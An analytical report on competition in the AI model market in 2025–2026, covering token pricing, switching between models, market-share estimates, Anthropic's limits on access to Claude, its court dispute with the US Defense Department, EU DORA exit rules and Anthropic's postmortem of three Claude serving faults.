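An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers once, so a customer's costs can rise even as the price per token falls. Suppose the maker of a contract-review tool uses 20,000 tokens per lease at $5 per million, or 10 cents a lease. The price then falls by 80%, to $1 per million, and the company replaces its single request with an agent that rereads clauses, looks up cases and checks its own work, using 200,000 tokens. Each lease now costs 20 cents, twice as much as before. The cost would have stayed the same if the agent had used 100,000 tokens. The agent may well produce a better review, but a company that had budgeted for an 80% saving would spend ten times what it planned.

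Agents now account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2026). Data from Ramp, which issues company cards and pays bills for businesses, show the same combination of cheaper tokens and steady bills. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the effective price firms paid for tokens fell by 41% between March and September 2026. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026), put the latest monthly fall at 21%, while total AI spending rose by 1.65% in October. If the two figures covered the same purchases, businesses would have used about 29% more tokens in a month.

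Customers who want the strongest models have faced higher list prices. The investor Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Within a week, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%.

Token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rental prices rose, as Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, so cheaper computing doesn't seem to explain the drop. Developers may be getting more tokens out of each chip, selling more of their cheaper models, or accepting lower margins. Price cuts that come from efficiency will probably last, but if developers are giving up profit to win market share, prices could rise again once some of them leave the market.

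### What happens when a new model comes out

Demirer and colleagues also looked for signs of switching. They collected daily prices and usage from OpenRouter's website, and used records of what individual firms ran through Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft and a third works partly for Amazon. Both companies sell access to models.

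A study of six successful launches on OpenRouter tracked the five most popular existing models from 20 days before each launch to 20 days after. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. In August, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week, helped by free access in a popular coding app, while use of rival models continued on its earlier trend. This suggests that model developers compete more for new work than for each other's existing customers.

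This method can miss gradual switching, though. Twenty days is too short for a large company to test a new model and move its software over. Turnover looks much greater over longer periods. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the rankings at some point that year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence: How Firms Buy and Sell AI* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), a journal article that also uses OpenRouter data, likewise reports frequent turnover among leading models and developers.

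Demirer and colleagues (2025) also estimated how strongly customers respond to price. Many companies host the same open-weight model, so customers can switch to a cheaper host without changing models. The researchers compared these hosts day by day and found a price elasticity of about −1.1, so a host that raises its price by 1% sells about 1.1% fewer tokens. A host that cut its price by 10% would sell about 12% more tokens but take in only 1% more revenue, from which it would have to pay for the extra computing.

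That is a surprisingly weak response for identical models. The standard formula for the most profitable price implies that a seller facing this elasticity should charge about ten times its cost of producing an extra token. A seller could hardly charge that much when 20 other hosts sell the same model, so customers probably respond much more over months than from one day to the next. The estimate also doesn't cover switching between different models, such as from Claude to GPT, which requires customers to retest their software.

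In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures surveyed technical leaders at start-ups and large companies. Only 11% of teams had switched providers in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025). Those who switched cited performance (61%) more often than price (36%), according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*.

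Changing models on OpenRouter takes very little programming, yet many users stay with old ones. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* suggests that testing a replacement may be expensive, that users may have built their applications around one model, or that the models may differ in ways users care about. Users who stay because the old model suits them better benefit from staying, but if they stay because testing is expensive, a developer can raise its price somewhat without losing them.

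Agents may make it harder to switch model providers. A company that runs many agents needs software to control what each may do and to handle failed steps, and model developers now sell this software too. In an August 2026 survey of 169 organisations, 28% said their main concern about leaving this control to a model provider was inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% said it was lock-in (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

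### How many businesses use several models

Estimates of multihoming, or using more than one model, differ widely. Fradkin (2025) found that it was common among apps on OpenRouter. On Azure, Demirer and colleagues found that slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month. The share using several had doubled in two years, but most of those firms still relied on one model for over 90% of their usage. In a survey of large companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 81% were using three or more model families (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*).

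Part of the gap comes from what each source counts. The 81% includes companies that are only testing a model. The Azure records leave out models a firm buys elsewhere, so a company that runs GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud appears to use one model. The records can also overstate choice, because nearly all the widely used models on Azure in that period came from OpenAI. A firm that uses two OpenAI models has no second supplier if OpenAI raises its prices or has an outage.

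Ramp's figures provide a more recent check. In October 2026, 44.8% of its business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI at all. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), or about half of those that paid for any AI. Some of these businesses may have had only a few employees trying a second chatbot, so the figure doesn't show how many could move their main work at short notice.

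A customer with a credible alternative can get better terms. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic has taken a hard line on discounts for business customers that use up the tokens they bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. A company that already uses OpenAI's models for some of its work can take advantage of that much faster than one that has never tested them.

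### Why published market shares disagree

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. In November, Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. On 30 November, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). These findings can all be true because they cover different customers and purchases.

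| Source | What it measures | What it leaves out | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Model spending at 100 large companies | Small firms and AI coding start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI |
| Menlo Ventures | Business spending on model APIs, partly from a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers | Chatbot subscriptions | Menlo, an investor in Anthropic |
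| Kharazian | Share of businesses that pay each developer | How much each business pays; firms that don't use Ramp | Ramp, which sells payment services |
| OpenRouter's rankings | Tokens and spending on OpenRouter | Direct contracts and purchases through large clouds | OpenRouter, which takes a fee on usage |

Each investor's survey found that the developer in its own portfolio had a little over half of the market. That is a good reason for caution, but the surveys were also eight months apart and covered different companies. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and many of these are technology companies that use the models heavily for coding. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding start-ups, which probably lowered Anthropic's share considerably. The large companies in their survey expected to give Anthropic only 18% of their spending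 in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

Figures from the same publisher can mislead when read as a series if they measure different things. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic's share of the business market at 32% in mid-2025, measured by usage. Menlo's comparable figure for spending in 2025 was 40%, so Anthropic gained 15 points in a year, not 23.

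OpenRouter's data are the most detailed but the least representative, covering just under 1% of the market for running models, as estimated by Nagle and Yue (2025). Counts of visits to chatbot websites are even less useful for measuring business purchases, because they mostly measure consumers, many of whom pay nothing. They also miss API use entirely, since one company's software contacts another's without anyone opening a web page.

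### What open-weight models do to prices and choice

Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter each had at least ten hosts, while most closed models had a single seller. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Weighted by usage, open-weight prices also changed more often, in 10.5% of weeks compared with 0.9% for closed models.

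Most customers still pay for closed models. In Nagle and Yue's data, closed models processed 80% of tokens at six times the price of open ones. In Menlo's 2026 survey, open models' share of business usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the survey, reports average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of usage comes to about 4% of spending, which is consistent with the survey's figures.

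Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss differences in ability, or that customers worry about privacy, reputation and support. A company that uses 10 billion tokens a month would save $5,700 by moving from closed to open models at Menlo's average prices. If the open model's extra mistakes cost $6,000 to correct, the company is better off staying with closed models. Open models therefore limit what developers can charge for translation or simple customer service much more than what they can charge for difficult programming. OpenAI's price cut for Luna, in the same week that Anthropic charged a record price for Fable 5, fits this pattern, although competition from other closed models could also explain the cut.

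Spending on open models is also concentrated. Chinese models account for 89% of spending on open models by US businesses in Menlo's survey. Moonshot AI's Kimi alone accounts for 61%, while Meta's Llama has 7%. This concentration affects prices less than it would with closed models, because Moonshot can't stop other hosts from undercutting it on a model it has already released. A customer with its own copy can also keep using it, subject to the licence, if the developer fails or changes its terms. But neither protection extends to the next version, which Moonshot could decide not to publish. Customers also need a site to download the models from, and Nvidia has agreed to buy the main one, Hugging Face.

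### Competition among a few, or a market closing up

The OECD reads the evidence as a highly oligopolistic market, meaning one with few important sellers, in which the leaders still face strong pressure from better models. It warns that the risks to competition are likely to grow, based partly on *Concentrating Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by the economists Korinek and Vipra. The OECD cites the paper on how early leaders could entrench themselves through data feedback, customer lock-in and models that help to improve themselves. It also lists economies of scale and vertical integration as risks.

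Training is a fixed cost, so a developer that sells more tokens can recover it at a lower price per token. Suppose two developers each spend $2 billion to train equally good models. One sells 10,000 trillion tokens before its model becomes obsolete and needs 20 cents per million tokens to recover the cost of training. The other sells a tenth as many and needs $2. The larger developer can therefore make money at prices too low for the smaller one to recover its training cost.

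Data feedback could widen the gap. A developer with more customers sees more examples of where its model fails and, if its contracts allow, can train the next model on them. The better model then attracts more customers. Vertical integration is another advantage, because a developer such as Google can get computing at cost and put its model into its own products.

Recent spending figures support this reading. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of business spending on AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, according to Menlo. The API market shares Menlo reports contribute about 4,070 points to the concentration index, up from 2,770 in 2025. By contrast, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, using a dataset that draws partly on OpenRouter. The results may differ because money is concentrating on the strongest models while tokens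 spread across many cheap ones. New entrants have also mostly offered open models, and the number of closed-model developers on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025.

The same figures also give some evidence against the view that scale and integration decide the winner. Google is the clearest case of integration and has vast amounts of data, yet its share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year. Anthropic, which rents most of its computing from competitors, overtook OpenAI. Large fixed costs also protect a leader less when models become obsolete within months, because the leader has to pay them again for each new generation. New competitors still appear. The share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3% in October 2026. But SpaceXAI has so much computing of its own that it rents some to Anthropic, so its success doesn't show that a developer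 without such resources could do the same.

Falling prices don't show whether the market will stay competitive, because developers racing to be among a few survivors would also cut prices. For now, customers with simple tasks can choose among dozens of interchangeable models, but those that need the strongest models have perhaps three or four sellers, which sometimes reserve their best models for selected customers.

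## Developers that limit or withdraw access to a model

A developer can refuse to sell access to a model to a customer that can afford it. It also decides which versions customers may use, what they may do with them and how much notice they get before any of this changes. Companies are generally free to choose their customers, and competition law limits that freedom mainly for dominant firms.

Three disputes over Claude, Anthropic's family of models, concerned who could use the models and for what. Anthropic cut off access for a coding company that its rival OpenAI was expected to buy. It later limited its strongest model to selected organisations. In the third dispute, the US Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and banned Claude when the company refused.

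### Windsurf and OpenAI

Windsurf makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and its users could choose which developer's model the assistant used. In May 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice before cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models. The cut covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*.

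Mohan said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a news round-up, reports that Windsurf quickly found other computing providers for the older Claude models. To reduce demand for Claude in the meantime, Windsurf cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its editor by a quarter. It also removed direct access to the Claude 3 models for free and trial users. According to The American Bazaar, those users and anyone who wanted the newer Claude Sonnet 4 had to supply a key from their own Anthropic account.

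The lack of Claude 4 probably hurt Windsurf more. Rival coding tools such as Cursor and Devin offered the model directly, so programmers who wanted it without opening a second account had a good reason to leave Windsurf. Windsurf's other suppliers kept the editor working but could not sell it Claude 4.

Anthropic first said it cut Windsurf's access to Claude because it was prioritizing scarce capacity. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan then confirmed that the main reason was Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI, and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. He also mentioned limited computing resources.

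The shortage of computing meant that Anthropic could cut Windsurf's access to Claude at little cost. Suppose 100 programmers used Claude through Windsurf, and after the cut 60 moved to other tools that offered Claude while 40 switched to Gemini. Anthropic would keep the revenue from the 60 and could sell the computing the other 40 had used to customers waiting for it. If Anthropic had spare capacity instead, it would lose the revenue from those 40. Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, and stood to gain if Windsurf weakened, though there is no evidence that this was a motive.

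OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and other senior staff, and Cognition, which makes Devin, bought the rest of the company. Cognition said at the time that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models, about six weeks after the cut. Windsurf had lost access because of who might own it, and the same could happen to any start-up that depends on one developer's model. A rival developer would pay less for such a start-up, since the product might lose its best model as soon as news of the sale got out.

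WIRED reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and that this broke its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that developers commonly evaluate each other's systems, and that its own API remained open to Anthropic.

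Anthropic said it would make one exception and continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which the two companies were also carrying out on each other's models that summer. In practice, evaluation is hard to separate from competitive use, because OpenAI's engineers can learn what to improve from a benchmark on which Claude writes better code. Anthropic can also narrow the exception at any time, so OpenAI's ability to test Claude for faults depends partly on Anthropic's goodwill.

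### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The company said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page about the access programme of the same name, says the new model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic hoped that limiting access would give the people who maintain important software time to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

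The programme began with eleven outside partners: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

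Participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits. At three input tokens per output token, the average price is $50 per million, so the full amount would pay for about 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 40 billion for each of the first 50 or so organisations if divided equally. Price was therefore little obstacle for the organisations Anthropic chose. Other organisations could not get access by offering to pay more.

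The OECD warned in June 2026 that developers could shut out rivals through selective access to the most capable models, which would benefit large incumbents in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance. It cited the Mythos release as an example of how early partnerships can create "implicit switching costs" and an undue competitive advantage. The Mythos launch partners fit this warning, since they include the three largest cloud companies, the makers of the main operating systems, two big security firms and the largest American bank.

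Switching costs arise as a partner builds its work around the model. Suppose CrowdStrike spends three months adapting its tools to Mythos while a smaller security company waits. If Anthropic then admits the smaller company, that company starts three months behind, and CrowdStrike has less reason to try another developer's model. The OECD did not measure these effects, and there are no public figures on whether excluded companies lost customers.

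Five of Anthropic's eleven launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom) also supply it with computing or chips, and all of those except Broadcom have invested in it or agreed to. Anthropic could have chosen its partners for security reasons alone, since much of the world runs on software from Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux community, and fixing flaws there protects the most people. The excluded companies benefit too, because a repair to Linux reaches everyone who installs the update. An authority could check whether the commercial ties affected the choice by comparing the organisations Anthropic admitted with similar ones it turned away.

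Some people were also sceptical about the danger itself. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the release to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back its language model GPT-2 because it might produce disinformation. Society later adjusted to much stronger models, and the secrecy had been good publicity. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI was predicting what people might do with GPT-2's text, whereas Mythos had already found flaws in real software, and people can check whether those flaws exist.

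WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but said it eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of that class safely. By September it had partly achieved this. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, reports that Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, which declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a weaker model. Vetted organisations can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

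This harms competition much less than the April arrangement did. A bank or software company outside the programme can now use the same model for ordinary work, so only businesses that need the restricted functions are at a disadvantage. These are mostly security and biology companies, and Anthropic's vetting determines whether they can compete on equal terms.

Holding a model back is also easier when there are few developers. Defenders keep their head start only until another company sells a model of similar ability, or publishes one that nobody can withdraw. If three developers can build such a model, they might all agree to be careful, but if thirty can, one of them would probably release it sooner, leaving defenders less time.

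### The Defense Department's demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) describes the relationship and its breakdown. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. With these terms in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

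That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept a clause permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

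The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the department gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude from their systems. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, a senior official in the department, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

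The government argues that elected leaders and the law should determine how the military uses its tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said Anthropic had suggested in a December 2025 meeting that the department could call in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. An officer in the middle of an operation can't reasonably wait for a company to answer. A company can also change its policy without a vote or a public hearing, and voters can't remove its executives.

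Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions, but argued that a developer knows best where its own model fails, and that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. It also argued that "lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) paraphrases Anthropic's lawyer as arguing in court that the department could "just not buy it" if it disliked these terms. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

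The second argument is stronger for surveillance than for weapons. The department has its own experts who can test whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon, while Congress would have to act to close gaps in surveillance law. But if a developer fills those gaps with its own judgement, a few executives decide how far the government may watch its citizens, even if they are cautious.

### Two courts and two laws

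Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026, because the department had relied on two laws.

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department used | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation under that law, the ban on federal use and the order to defence contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the department's systems and its contractors' work on them |
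| Latest decision | 27 August 2026: largely for Anthropic | 25 September 2026: for the department, by two votes to one |
| State of the case | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating its right to free speech, without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that the department had exceeded its authority under the procurement law. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system and doesn't authorise a ban on contractors' unrelated business. The department remains free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

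In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the exclusion in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

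The two decisions differ most on whether the department had reason to fear sabotage. In California, Anthropic gave evidence that it can't see the department's prompts or alter a model after delivery, and the government did not rebut it. The government relied instead on the possibility of Anthropic secretly changing a model's behaviour before delivery. Katsas found a similar fear reasonable, writing that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

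The department and its cloud suppliers test every new version, but tests of any developer's models can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than others. Anthropic differed by openly objecting to certain uses. That objection gives it a possible motive to interfere, but a company planning to interfere secretly would have had little reason to announce its views first.

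CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling also leaves other contractors less certain about what could make them a risk. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges took key definitions from a dictionary instead of from what Congress said about the threats it had in mind.

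Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on. Unless the full court intervenes, the department can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

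### Bargaining power on both sides

The department had good alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but another willing developer could still supply AI for them. Similarly, a front company looking for restricted chips has a better chance of getting them when there are more sellers to try.

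If Claude had been the only capable model, Anthropic's two prohibitions would have had almost the force of law without any legislature's approval. The government would also have had more reason to carry out its threat to compel the company. Competition among developers prevents a single company from blocking a government's use of AI, but it also weakens any safety limit that one developer sets alone. Limits that must hold for every supplier have to come from legislation or an agreement among the developers.

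The alternatives were not perfect substitutes, though. The department needed up to 180 days to remove Claude. In April, while the exclusion was in force, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun using Mythos. Anthropic had briefed officials on the model before its release, and senior White House staff met Amodei to discuss working together. Anthropic's control over a model that was unavailable elsewhere probably improved its position with a government that was still fighting it in court.

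The department's power came more from its influence over other customers than from its own purchases. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least twenty times as much. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence.

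### Exit plans in European financial law

Windsurf had less than five days to replace a model, while the Defense Department allowed itself six months. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial companies to prepare for such a change. It covers the digital services they buy from outside suppliers, which would normally include a model that a bank uses through an API.

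The strictest rules apply to services that support a "critical or important" function, such as payments. Before signing a contract for such a service, a firm must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on that provider, or a closely connected one, for other services. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, including using a different provider.

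Firms can easily overlook their dependence on a model developer. A bank might buy fraud-detection software from one company and a payments assistant from another, without realizing that both products send requests to Claude. A single decision by Anthropic could then stop both. DORA therefore also requires firms to examine the risks from their suppliers' subcontractors.

For critical functions, the firm must also have a documented and tested plan for leaving the provider without interrupting its business. Its contract must include an adequate transition period, during which the provider keeps the service running. If a bank needs 60 days to test a replacement model and its contract guarantees 90 days of continued service, it can switch without a gap. If it had no such clause and got five days' notice, it would have to go 55 days without a model or use one it hadn't finished testing. An open-weight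 model on the bank's own computers could also serve as a fallback if it performs well enough.

Even if these rules had applied to Windsurf, they would have solved only part of its problem. A transition period covers the service in the contract, so Windsurf would have kept access to Claude 3 for a while but gained no right to Claude 4. DORA also does not entitle a bank to join a restricted programme such as the one for Mythos. Small firms may also struggle to negotiate the clauses they need, because large providers tend to offer standard contracts.

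DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a provider as critical to the whole financial sector. They consider how many firms rely on the provider, how important those firms are and how easily they could replace it. The authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but no specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also develop models, but they qualified as suppliers of cloud and other computing services. The authorities are supposed to update the list every year, and they could add a model developer as more banks use its models for important work.

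A designated provider has a lead overseer, who can demand information, inspect its premises and recommend changes, for example to how it handles outages or ends contracts. The overseer can fine a provider that withholds information but can't force it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the provider, and the banks would then need to use their exit plans.

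## The 2025 Claude faults on three kinds of chip

In August and September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic was running Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, partly to depend less on any one supplier, and two of the faults occurred only on TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, is the main account of what went wrong.

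Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones. By late August the complaints were more frequent and persistent, so the company opened an investigation, which uncovered all three faults.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer Claude Sonnet 4 with a window of a million tokens and had set up separate servers for this. From 5 August, its routing software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, and the answers were worse. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which mistakenly sent many more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

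The routing was also "sticky", so a user's follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first. If requests had been misrouted independently at the initial 0.8% rate, a programmer who sent 100 of them would have had a 55% chance of at least one bad answer (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). With sticky routing, fewer people got bad answers, but those who did tended to get several in a row. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

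Misrouting affected a smaller share of Claude requests made through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, and the correction reached its own services and Google's by 16 September. In its account, Anthropic does not link this fault to a particular kind of chip.

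### Corrupted output on TPU servers

For each token of an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then chooses one. On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers behind its own API. As a result, a feature meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

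The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change. It then added a test for unexpected characters to its checks on new software. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by this fault or by the compiler error.

### How a compiler error dropped the best token

The software that chooses the next token usually picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities. To avoid nonsense, it first discards the least likely tokens. "Top-p" sampling does this by keeping the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

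After Claude writes "The capital of France is", the most likely next tokens might be "Paris" (90%), "a" (5%), "located" (3%) and "Lyon" (1.5%). These add up to 99.5%, so software with a threshold of 0.99 keeps these four and discards the rest. It will nearly always choose "Paris". If a fault removes "Paris" from the list, the chances of the other three rise to about 53%, 32% and 16%. "Lyon" is now ten times as likely, even though the model's calculation was correct. More often the software picks "a", and Claude can still finish the sentence sensibly with "a city called Paris".

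Anthropic had seen a similar fault in December 2024. When the temperature, a setting for randomness, is zero, the model should always choose the most probable token, but Anthropic's TPU software occasionally dropped that token. Claude calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but XLA, the TPU compiler, converted some of the steps to 32 bits because the TPU handles those faster. Because of this difference in precision, steps that should have produced the same highest probability sometimes produced different ones.

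In a simplified version of the problem, one step finds that the highest probability of any token is 0.4012. The next step keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4012, but it uses 16-bit copies of the probabilities, in which 0.4012 is rounded to 0.4004, so it discards the most probable token.

Engineers added a workaround for temperature zero. In late August 2025 (Anthropic's account gives both the 25th and the 26th), they installed a rewrite of the sampling code that properly fixed the precision problem, and they removed the workaround, which had been hiding another error. The TPU software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly across the many chips that share a model. The method should have made mistakes only among the least likely tokens. Because of a compiler bug, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations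 and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together).

Engineers saw the error in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. Users' reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the same error, so Anthropic reversed the change there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. Anthropic also switched to an exact ranking method, which was slightly slower, and worked with Google's compiler team on a fix.

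### What running on three platforms changed

Running Claude on several platforms limited the damage from the two TPU faults. Requests that went to GPUs or Trainium avoided both, and so did customers of Bedrock and Vertex AI. But if Google was also running Claude on TPUs, Vertex AI customers were protected by having a separate deployment that had not received the faulty changes, rather than by different chips.

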